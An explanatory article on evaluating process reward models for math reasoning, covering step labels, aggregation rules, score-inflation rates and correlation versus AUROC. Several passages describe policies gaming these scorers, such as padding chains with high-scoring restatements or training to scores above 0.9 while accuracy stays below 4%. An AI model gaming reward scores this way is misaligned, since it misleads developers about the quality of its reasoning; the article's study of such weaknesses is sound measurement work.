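# Evaluating process reward models: score inflation and correlation with correctness

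## What process reward models score and what counts as correct

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning that a large language model writes out before answering a question. It takes the question and the steps so far and returns a number for the newest step, usually between 0 and 1. A PRM is typically a language model itself, fine-tuned to output this number. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists applications to code, robotics and software agents.

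Take a short problem. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 18 pens and shares the rest equally among 6 pupils. How many pens does each pupil get? A model might write:

1. Five boxes of 12 pens make 60 pens.
2. The teacher keeps 18, which leaves 42.
3. Sharing 42 pens among 6 pupils gives 8 each.
4. Each pupil gets 8 pens.

Dividing 42 by 6 gives 7, so step 3 and the final answer are wrong. A complete step-by-step solution like this is called a chain. A PRM might score its four steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, with the 0.2 indicating that the mistake is in step 3. An outcome reward model, the earlier design, gives the whole chain a single score. A low score would suggest an error but not show which step contains it.

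Process and outcome reward models differ mainly in their training labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) built both from the same language model and had both make a prediction after every step. The outcome model learned to predict whether the full solution would end in the right answer, and the process model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the outcome model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answer labels it had trained on. They cautioned that this might be specific to GSM8K, their dataset of grade-school word problems.

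### Right answers and right steps

"Correct" can therefore mean two things. The final-answer label records whether a chain ends in the right answer, which a program can check against an answer key. The process label records whether the steps themselves are correct, which a reader has to judge. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions annotated by experts. Its process label is the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. It ignores all later steps because their correctness is debatable. For example, step 4 of the pens chain is false but follows from step 3, so a PRM that gives it 0.8 has not clearly made a mistake.

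The final-answer label and the process label disagree when a wrong step leads to a right answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s, which leaves 1/4. The final-answer label is "correct" because 1/4 is right, but the process label places an error at step 1 because cancelling digits is invalid. Such cases are common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on the hardest set. It is rare for sound steps to end in an answer marked wrong, because that requires a faulty problem or answer key.

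A PRM that judges steps well should give the 16/64 chain a low score, but that score counts as a mistake if the label is final-answer correctness. A claim that a PRM's scores "track correctness" is therefore incomplete without the label used. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of five PRM-style models, used a program to compare each chain's final answer with the reference, so its correlations are between score and final-answer correctness. Uesato and colleagues reported both final-answer errors and step errors. They counted wrong steps only among solutions with right answers, because a simple answer check misses those errors.

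Process labels also depend on what counts as a wrong step. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained its verifier on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and these labels mark the first step that lacks justification. ProcessBench annotators were told to mark such a gap only if the soundness of the whole solution depended on it. A true but unsupported step can therefore be wrong under one convention and right under the other. Lean can also reject a sound step because of a clerical error. In one *LeanPRM* example, the mathematics was sound, but the step failed because its formal version named a library result in a form that Lean did not accept.

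### Where the training labels come from

Training a PRM requires many reasoning chains with a label on each step. Most of these labels come from human annotators, a language model acting as judge, or Monte Carlo estimation, and formal checkers are a more recent source.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake. They then labelled all the steps before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, and released them as PRM800K. Their annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project stopped at the first negative one. A neutral step was correct and reasonable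 but made no progress, and the researchers counted it as positive in the final scoring. Human labels can also be wrong, and OpenAI accepted annotators who agreed with its own reference labels at least 75% of the time.

Paying experts to read chains at this scale is expensive, but a language model can read them instead. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters to verify each step in 860,000 reasoning chains. Any errors the model makes end up in the labels.

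Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity by repeated random sampling, does without a reader altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a chain off after a given step and had another language model, the completer, finish the solution N times. A program then counted the number K of finished solutions that reached the known right answer. The count yields a label in one of two forms:

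- soft label = K/N
- hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

With N = 8, Wang and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the completer's chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that K/N is only a sample, so repeating the procedure could give a different K. If the true chance of success from some step is 0.5, the soft label will fall between 0.25 and 0.75 in about 93% of repetitions. Hard labels are lenient, because a step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten still has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which is enough to label it "correct". Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that stricter cut-offs produced worse PRMs, and they recommend the lenient one to anyone who has to rely on this method.

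### Predicting success versus judging a step

More completions would reduce the sampling error, but the label would still measure the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from this point on.

Suppose the completer continues the pens chain from step 3, which wrongly gives 42 divided by 6 as 8. A capable model may notice that 6 times 8 is 48, go back, and answer 7. If it does so in 3 of 8 attempts, the wrong step receives a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. On a difficult problem, a correct opening step gets a 0 if the completer fails to solve the rest in all eight attempts. A PRM that fits these labels well has learned to predict the completer's results. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRM in almost the same way, as estimating only the completer's potential to reach the correct final answer.

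Ding and colleagues also examined where these labeling errors occur. They ran four completers on the ProcessBench solutions and compared the estimated position of the first error with the position experts marked. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer seldom solved. Labels were more accurate overall on problems it usually solved, but the remaining mistakes tended to place the error too late, because the completer had recovered from a wrong step and the step was accepted as correct. A stronger completer will not by itself eliminate labeling errors, since it can also recover from wrong steps.

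In reinforcement learning, a value model predicts eventual success from the current state. Zhang and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo labels apply the principles of a value model to a process reward model (PRM), which should instead judge the current step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) define a PRM as a model that scores whether steps are correct, but note that other work defines it as a model that predicts eventual success. *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, uses the second definition.

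A forecast of whether a step will lead to the right answer may well be more useful than a judgment of the step itself for deciding which half-finished solution to continue. Problems arise when someone reads the forecast as such a judgment. Wang and colleagues defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, because they considered reaching a well-founded answer the purpose of reasoning. They conceded that this definition introduces some noise. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, chose Monte Carlo labels after a PRM trained on PRM800K proved easy to exploit when used with their own models, and they describe the resulting scores as value estimates.

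Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on the same 860,000 chains, once with Monte Carlo labels and once with judge labels, and tested how well they found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. They scored the PRMs by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, out of 100. Monte Carlo labels gave 40.1 and judge labels 46.5. Human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third of the data, but they were for different chains, so that comparison is less controlled. When the same PRMs picked one of eight answers and were scored on whether the final answer was correct, the Monte Carlo version did slightly better than the other two.

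### From step scores to a chain score

Many uses require one score per chain, which means combining the step scores. Four aggregation rules are common. The table applies them to the pens chain and, for comparison, to a chain that scores 0.6 at every step.

| Aggregation rule | Calculation for the pens chain | Pens chain | Four steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
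| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Last step | fourth score | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The mean and the last step rank the pens chain higher, the minimum ranks it lower, and the product does not distinguish the two chains. The PRM is the same in every row, so a result reported for a PRM in practice depends on both the PRM and the rule that reduces its step scores to one number. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) therefore treats the step scorer and the rule as separate components that each need their own audit.

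Which rule makes sense for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that every step is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score. The product is slightly biased against long solutions, because four steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.81 and ten multiply to 0.60. Using the minimum score avoids this bias and treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues compared the two rules and found that the choice hardly mattered.

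For a PRM with Monte Carlo labels, multiplying the step scores has no such justification. Each score is already a forecast for the whole solution, and successive forecasts overlap heavily, so multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. Taking the minimum has a related problem, because one pessimistic early forecast can give a low score to a solution that later succeeds. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score, which covers the entire solution. When they tested picking one answer out of eight, the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum for several Monte Carlo PRMs, but the pattern was reversed for PRMs with human or judge labels. Snell and colleagues also chose the last step's score. Researchers have not always matched the method to the type of score, however. Wang and colleagues, following Lightman and colleagues, had used the minimum with Monte Carlo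 labels.

Keeping only the last score, as recommended, turns the PRM into an outcome reward model. Once a chain has stated its answer, the completer has nothing left to add, so the Monte Carlo label of that last step is just the final-answer label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this use departs from the purpose of PRMs. Their test rewarded correct final answers regardless of the steps.

The mean is also common, and *FunPRM* calls it the typical choice for picking among answers. With either kind of PRM, it is easier to defend as a rough grade of overall quality than as a test of whether a chain is correct, because one fatal step among many good ones barely changes it. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026), on training models for medical questions, adds that a model can raise its mean score by writing more high-scoring steps around a bad one, but this does not raise its minimum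 score.

### What developers use the scores for

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N chains for one problem, and the final answer is taken from the chain the PRM scores highest. Variants add up the scores of all chains that reach the same answer and pick the answer with the largest total.

PRMs can also guide a search over incomplete chains. In beam search, the model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores the resulting partial chains, and the program extends the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. A scoring error here can do more than misrank a chain, because a discarded chain is never completed.

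Finally, researchers can use the scores to train the policy, the model that writes the chains. Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy at the end of each step, whereas an outcome reward model gives a single reward at the end of the answer. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and trained the policy on the resulting chains. Training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever scores well, including anything the PRM scores well by mistake.

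In each of these uses, the scores can be too high for the reasoning they rate, and they can stop distinguishing correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

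## What it means for scores to be inflated

Papers on PRMs use four standards to judge whether a score is inflated, meaning too high. A score can be inflated by one standard and accurate by another.

Shihab and colleagues compare a chain's scores before and after a label-preserving edit, which changes the chain's text but not its correctness. If putting "clearly" in front of every step raises the score, the rise cannot reflect better reasoning. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the chain should have scored.

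Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compare the score with the real chance of success, which is what a soft label estimates. That chance depends on which model continues the chain, so a score of 0.8 can be accurate for a strong model and inflated for a weak one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, therefore split the error into the PRM's error about the model that produced its training labels and the error from switching to another model. Suppose the first model succeeds from some step 75% of the time and a weaker model succeeds 40% of the time. A score of 0.8 is then 0.4 too high for the weaker model, with 0.05 coming from the PRM's error about the first model and 0.35 from the switch.

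Third, a score can be inflated relative to what a wrong step deserves. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls high scores on plausible but incorrect steps "overcredit". Finding such steps requires process labels, and researchers usually measure how often this happens by the false positive rate, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts as correct.

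The fourth is with accuracy during training. When a policy trains on a PRM's scores, a rising average score should mean that its answers are improving. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model this way and saw scores above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising after the success rate had peaked and begun to fall. Two averages are enough to reveal this kind of inflation, without anyone identifying a particular chain whose score is too high. (A paper on general reward models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), had used "reward inflation" for something different. As the reward model itself trained for longer, its scores grew, but the gap between preferred and rejected responses hardly changed.)

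Two of these comparisons can disagree about the same score. For the wrong step in the pens chain, which has a soft label of 0.375, a score of 0.375 matches the estimated chance of success but is too high as a judgment of the step. If adding a few redundant sentences to a finished chain with sound steps and the right answer raises its score from 0.6 to 0.8, the new score is inflated relative to the old one but still lower than a correct chain should get. A PRM that gives 0.9 to everything scores wrong steps far too high, even though its scores never rise after an edit.

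"Inflated" can also describe an evaluation, as when Zhang and colleagues apply the word to best-of-N results. The test checks only answers, so a PRM that tolerates flawed reasoning is not penalized, and its result is inflated as a measure of how well it checks steps. This can happen even when all its scores are low, because best-of-N uses only their order. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model acting as judge, because a judge that knows an attempt's outcome can simply repeat it. Telling the judge how each attempt had ended raised its measured ability to discriminate by 0.103, to 0.831, on the same attempts and with the same instructions.

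### Measuring a rise after an edit

Shihab and colleagues express the comparison with the unedited chain in two numbers. Let S be a chain's score before the edit and S′ its score afterwards. Over all the chains in a test:

- mean score change = the average of S′ − S
- score-inflation rate = the share of chains for which S′ > (1 + t) × S

They score a chain by taking the mean of its step scores. They set t to 0.1, so a chain counts as inflated if its score rises by more than 10% of its old value.

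By that rule, the pens chain scores 0.70 and would have to exceed 0.77 to count as inflated. Suppose someone inserts a sentence after step 2 repeating that 42 pens remain, and the PRM scores it 0.9 while the other scores stay the same. The chain's mean rises only to 0.74. With three such sentences it rises to 0.79, and the chain counts as inflated because it is still just as wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues report the difference S′ − S without a threshold. Across four kinds of harmless edit and two PRMs, its average was between −0.01 and −0.04. These figures cannot be compared directly with those of Shihab and colleagues, because Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score as the chain score for one PRM and the lowest step score for the other.

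A substantial share of chains can count as inflated even when the mean score falls. When Shihab and colleagues added restatements to chains scored by Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues' PRM, the inflation rate was 22.4% but the mean change was −0.027. The chains that did not count as inflated must therefore have lost more than 0.034 on average. A reader who saw only the rate could conclude that restatements raise scores, when on average they lowered them slightly.

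### Where the rate misleads

A relative threshold requires a larger absolute gain from high scores than from low ones. A chain that moves from 0.02 to 0.03 has gained 50% and counts, although both scores are very low. A chain that moves from 0.80 to 0.87 has gained seven times as much but does not count, because its threshold is 0.88. Medical researchers face the same problem when they sort patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who did not. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* warns that percentage changes become unstable when the starting value is small, and that a cut-off puts nearly identical patients into different groups. It recommends using such counts to complement an analysis of the underlying changes.

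If scores are capped at 1, a chain that starts above 0.909 also cannot count as inflated, because 1.1 times its score is more than 1. These chains are still included in the total used to calculate the inflation rate, so if 60% of a PRM's chains start above 0.909, its rate cannot exceed 40%. A PRM that scores nearly everything highly will therefore look resistant to inflation, even if it overscores wrong steps more than any other PRM.

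The 10% rule fails for negative scores because multiplying a negative score by 1.1 lowers it. Shihab and colleagues define a PRM's output as any real number, and one of the defences they tested subtracts 0.02 per step from the chain score before applying the rule. A 20-step chain with a score of 0.3 then has an adjusted score of −0.1 and a threshold of −0.11, so the defence would flag the chain even if nobody had edited it.

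The rate also depends on the aggregation rule. *StrictPRMBench* takes a chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 and calculates how removing the third step changes the product and the geometric mean, which for four steps is the fourth root of the product of the scores. The table adds the other common rules and assumes the remaining step scores stay the same, although a real PRM would rescore the shortened chain.

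| Aggregation rule | Before | After | Change | Counts at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.454 | 0.648 | +42.9% | yes |
| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.800 | +14.3% | yes |
| Geometric mean | 0.821 | 0.865 | +5.4% | no |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.867 | +5.1% | no |
| Last step | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0% | no |

With the same PRM and the same edit, the score is therefore inflated under two aggregation rules but not under the other three. Under the product rule, deleting a step raises the score because the product is biased against long solutions, whether or not the argument needed that step.

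### What the rate needs beside it

Suppose every chain scores 0.5, and an edit raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The inflation rate is 50%, which looks severe, but the mean change is zero because the edit only made the scores noisier.

Reporting the mean change prevents the wrong conclusion here, but an edit with no effect would also have a mean change of zero. The share of chains with an equally large fall distinguishes the two cases, since it is 50% for the noisy edit and 0% for the edit with no effect. "Equally large" needs a careful definition when changes are percentages. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* points out that if one number is 25% larger than another, the second is only 20% smaller than the first. A rise above 1.1 × S therefore corresponds to a fall below S / 1.1, which is a drop of about 9.1%. With that definition,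 undoing an edit turns every counted rise into a counted fall.

Even when an edit really does raise scores more often than it lowers them, this does not show that its content was the cause, since any change to the text may shift scores. A harmless-edit control, which makes a comparable change with no suspect content, provides a baseline. Shihab and colleagues ran one by inserting neutral filler, but reported its effect only on the correlation between score and correctness. It is therefore unknown how many of the 22.4% would have risen after any insertion of similar length.

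*StrictPRMBench* measured how often a chain's product score rose, by any amount, after a step was deleted. As a control, it compared deletions of steps the argument needed with deletions of redundant steps. For all seven scoring models on both datasets, scores rose less often when the deleted step was needed. The difference was 41 percentage points for Math-Shepherd on GSM8K. Without the control, frequent rises after needed steps were deleted would suggest that PRMs reward gaps in reasoning. The paired deletions usually came from different problems, so the match is imperfect, but the scores evidently depended on which kind of step was missing.

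The rate should also be reported separately for correct and incorrect chains. Suppose an edit inflates the scores of 10% of correct chains and 50% of incorrect ones. The overall rate is 30% if the test has equal numbers of each, but 18% with the same PRM if 80% of the chains are correct. Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted half of their chains and published one rate for each combination of PRM and edit, so their figures partly depend on that mixture. With equal numbers, the overall rate would also be 30% if the edit inflated 50% of correct chains and 10% of incorrect ones, but the PRM would then mostly be raising scores that should be high.

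One could object that a higher score on a correct chain does no harm, because a correct chain should score highly. This is true in a narrow sense for best-of-N selection judged by final answers. If scores rise only on chains with the right answer, the selection can change from a wrong answer to a right one, but not the reverse.

The rise in score can still change which answer is chosen, even though it has nothing to do with the reasoning. Suppose a correct chain scores 0.60 and an incorrect one scores 0.65. If padding raises the correct chain to 0.70, the correct answer is chosen. If the padding had raised the incorrect chain's score instead, the wrong answer would have been chosen. The first case counts as a correct selection by the PRM, although the padding decided it.

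A right answer also does not guarantee a sound chain. *StrictPRMBench* took sets of 32 candidate chains and replaced one candidate in each with a copy of a top-ranked chain with a needed step removed. Under the product rule, the selection moved to this damaged copy on 2.7% to 32.0% of GSM8K problems, depending on the scoring model. The benchmark's older summaries record no case in which this change in selection turned a right answer into a wrong one, though the data needed to recheck this are missing. Checking only final answers would miss the omitted step, which makes the solution worse for a student trying to follow it.

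The objection is even weaker in training, because giving a policy more reward for padding its correct chains encourages padding, which may carry over to problems it gets wrong.

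## What correlation with correctness measures

A PRM whose scores are too high may still score correct chains above incorrect ones. Researchers often test for this by correlating chain scores with correctness labels across a set of chains. They usually use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

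For a yes/no label, researchers code correct chains as 1 and incorrect chains as 0. Pearson correlation is the covariance of score and label divided by the product of their standard deviations, and with this coding it simplifies to:

correlation = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the mean score of the correct chains, M₀ is the mean score of the incorrect chains, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of chains that are correct.

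The formula depends on the gap between the two means but not on their level. If a PRM inflates every score by a constant, such as 0.2, M₁ and M₀ rise equally and s is unchanged, so the correlation stays the same.

### The share of correct chains

Because the formula includes p, the same PRM can have very different correlations on different test sets. Suppose correct chains score 0.7 on average and incorrect chains 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. If half the chains are correct, the overall standard deviation is 0.28 and the correlation is 0.71. If 95% are correct, the correlation is only 0.40, although the PRM scores each kind of chain as before.

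This problem is familiar in psychology, and *When effect sizes disagree* (McGrath and Meyer) shows that it can change a study's conclusions. One remedy is to calculate the correlation as if the two groups were the same size. *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation* (Luck, 2020) gives the corrected value as d / √(d² + 4), where d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the example, d is 2, so the corrected correlation is 0.71 for both test sets.

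The effect is large enough to matter when comparing published figures. Shihab and colleagues report a correlation of 0.381 for Math-Shepherd on their half-corrupted test set before any edit. If half the chains in that set were correct, the same gap and spread in scores would give a correlation of about 0.18 on a set where 95% are correct.

Correlation can be well below 1 even when every correct chain outscores every incorrect one. If the scores as a whole follow a normal distribution, such a perfect ranking gives a correlation of about 0.8 when half the chains are correct and 0.47 when 95% are. A correlation of 0.4 can therefore be mediocre on one test set and close to the maximum on another.

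AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct chain outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. If scores are normally distributed within each group, AUROC in the example is about 0.92 for both test sets. Smithson, in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*, notes that AUROC is robust to outliers and doesn't change under any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order.

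AUROC stays constant here because the example changes only the proportion of correct chains. A real test set with more correct chains usually has easier problems or chains from a stronger policy, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so AUROC can change too.

The lower correlation also reflects a practical difficulty that AUROC does not capture. Suppose a developer rejects every chain that scores below 0.5. In both test sets, this removes 84% of the incorrect chains and 16% of the correct ones. The share of rejected chains that are incorrect is 84% when half of all chains are correct, but only 22% when 95% are correct.

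### Pooling chains from different problems

Most test sets contain several chains for each of many problems, and researchers often calculate one correlation across all the chains. A PRM can achieve a high pooled correlation just by giving higher scores to chains for easier problems.

Suppose a PRM scores equal numbers of chains from an easy problem and a hard one. Every chain on the easy problem scores 0.9 and 90% are correct, while every chain on the hard problem scores 0.3 and 10% are correct. Across both problems, the correct chains average 0.84 and the incorrect ones 0.36. The standard deviation of all the scores is 0.3, so the correlation is 0.48 / 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.8. But best-of-N selection would be no better than picking at random, because the PRM gives every answer to a given problem the same score.

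Switching to AUROC does not help if the chains are still pooled. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a nearly identical example in which AUROC is 0.9 across two questions but 0.5 (chance) within each. They also studied token-level certainty, a measure of how strongly a model favours particular words as it writes. In all 20 combinations of five models and four certainty measures, certainty was better at identifying questions the model tended to answer correctly than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

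Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference for a language model acting as judge. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. On 512 mathematics problems with right/wrong labels, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Only 30% of the variation in those labels was between problems, compared with 81% for the chatbot prompts, so a judge had less to gain by recognizing easy problems.

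Including obviously bad answers can also raise the correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the original four answers.

Both problems could affect the correlations that Shihab and colleagues report, because they pooled chains from 1,000 problems and inserted many of the errors themselves. They reviewed 200 corrupted chains and found that 98% kept the style of the original, so a PRM is less likely to be able to spot them by style alone. Inserted errors may still be easier to detect than those a model makes on its own.

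Pooling can also hide a PRM's ability to rank answers. Suppose the correct chain for one problem scores 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.8, while for another problem they score 0.3 and 0.2. The PRM ranks both pairs correctly, but the pooled correlation is 0.16 because most of the variation in scores is between the problems and is unrelated to correctness.

### Correlation loss

Shihab and colleagues test how a label-preserving edit affects a PRM by subtracting the correlation after the edit from the correlation before it. They call the difference "correlation collapse", but "correlation loss" is more neutral, since the difference may be small or negative. Both correlations use the same chains and labels, so the share of correct chains, p, stays constant and can't cause a loss.

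An edit does not have to favour incorrect chains to reduce the correlation. Shihab and colleagues prove that it is enough for the edit to add random noise that is unrelated to both correctness and the original scores. If the original scores have standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation η, then:

new correlation = old correlation × σ / √(σ² + η²)

Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the scores multiplies their correlation with correctness by 0.71. This lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.42, a loss of 0.18, but lowers a correlation of 0.10 to 0.07, a loss of only 0.03. Because of this floor effect, a PRM's correlation can't fall much if it starts near zero, unless the edit makes incorrect chains score higher than correct ones.

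RLHFlow-PRM, one of the five models that Shihab and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.100 before any edit. They attribute its near-zero and negative losses in correlation mostly to this low starting point and do not treat them as a sign of robustness. A loss is therefore hard to interpret without the starting correlation. Dividing the loss by the starting correlation gives 29% for both PRMs in the noise example, but this ratio is unstable when the starting correlation is low.

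Pearson correlation can also fall even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose two correct chains score 0.9 and 0.8 and two incorrect ones score 0.2 and 0.1. If an edit changes these scores to 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.79. Both correct chains still outscore both incorrect ones, so AUROC remains 1, and best-of-N would pick the same chain.

### Choosing a measure

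Spearman's rank correlation avoids this sensitivity to spacing by replacing each score with its rank before calculating the correlation. It still depends on the share of correct chains. If 95% of chains are correct, even a perfect ranking without tied scores gives a correlation of only 0.38.

Within-problem pairwise accuracy pairs correct chains with incorrect chains for the same problem and measures how often the correct one scores higher. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as an AUROC for each problem and then average over problems. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines a similar measure that pools the pairs from all problems, which gives more weight to problems with more pairs. Ten chains make 25 pairs if five are correct, but only nine if nine are correct. Both methods exclude problems whose chains are all correct or all incorrect, which is reasonable because selection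 can't change the result there.

The table compares the four measures on the examples above. The first two columns of results treat the chains as answers to a single problem.

| Measure | What it measures | Half correct | 95% correct | Easy and hard problem | Both pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely scores follow the label on a straight line | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
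| Rank correlation | How closely the order of scores follows the label | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | How often a correct chain outscores an incorrect one from anywhere in the test set | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Within-problem pairwise accuracy | How often a correct chain outscores an incorrect one for the same problem | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The within-problem measure is the most relevant of the four for best-of-N, but it averages over pairs, while best-of-N depends on the highest-scoring chain. Suppose a problem has four correct chains and four incorrect ones. If one incorrect chain scores highest and the other three score lowest, pairwise accuracy is 75%, but best-of-N selects an incorrect chain.

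The treatment of ties can also affect measured agreement. GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the answer pairs in Landesberg's test. When its scores differed, it agreed with the reference about which answer was better 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowers this to 55.2%.

Comparisons between problems matter when a developer applies one cut-off to all chains or selects training data from many problems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect on best-of-N but can change which answers a developer selects from the whole pool. They trained two reward models on rated chatbot answers, matched except that only one had each prompt's average rating as a target. The model trained without that target ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, getting 76.1% of pairs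 right against 75.3%. But when each model selected the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers it chose had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's, on a scale from 0 to 4. A pooled measure is therefore appropriate for selecting answers across prompts, even though it can be misleading for best-of-N.

### Two examples from November 2026

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores a whole chain from the policy's internal activations instead of its text. To test whether the scores reflected the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, they had another language model, GLM-5.1, rate six chains per question on 200 questions for each of two policies. They then correlated these ratings with the reward model's scores, separately for correct and incorrect answers.

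Among correct answers, the scores correlated with overall quality at 0.40 for the smaller policy and 0.36 for the larger one. These chains all have correct final answers, so the correlation can't come from the reward model just recognizing right answers. Among incorrect answers, the highest correlation for the smaller policy was with conciseness, at 0.57 (0.39 for the larger policy).

Splitting the chains by correctness does not solve the pooling problem, because easy questions may get both higher scores and better ratings. Han and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the question, correctness and length. The remaining correlation with overall quality was 0.32 for the smaller policy and 0.33 for the larger one, so differences between questions explain at most part of the result. The ratings still come from a single model, and agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement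 with expert process labels would be.

*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports both correlation and AUROC with final-answer correctness on GSM8K. Its rewards for training small models to use a calculator come from fixed rules, not a learned PRM. The reward for using the calculator properly had a correlation of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.78. The reward for process discipline, which covers things like format and length, had a correlation of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.69, and the reward for similarity to a reference solution had 0.29 and 0.63. Reporting AUROC as well as correlation is useful because AUROC is easier to compare across test sets with different shares of correct answers.

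The combined reward did better, at 0.68 and 0.84, but it includes a term for the correctness of the final answer, so some of this association is built in. Even so, the figures are lower than the published weights suggest. A correct answer earns at least 2 points before any length penalty, while an incorrect one earns at most 1.75 if the similarity reward, like the others, cannot exceed 1. AUROC should therefore be 1 unless length penalties often push correct answers below incorrect ones. Dixit and colleagues do not explain why it is lower.

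## How inflation and correlation come apart

An edit can inflate a PRM's scores without weakening their correlation with correctness, and it can weaken the correlation without inflating the scores. Six chains are enough to show both. Suppose three correct chains score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and three incorrect ones score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.93. Consider three label-preserving edits:

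- Case A adds 0.15 to every score.
- Case B swaps two scores across the groups, so the correct chain at 0.7 falls to 0.3 and the incorrect chain at 0.3 rises to 0.7.
- Case C adds 0.3 to the incorrect chains only.

| | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | Mean change | Inflation rate | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | – | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
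| Case A | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.15 | 100% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Case B | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Case C | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.15 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Shihab and colleagues measure inflation and correlation separately, noting that scores can rise consistently for both correct and incorrect chains, as in Case A, or change order with no net rise, as in Case B.

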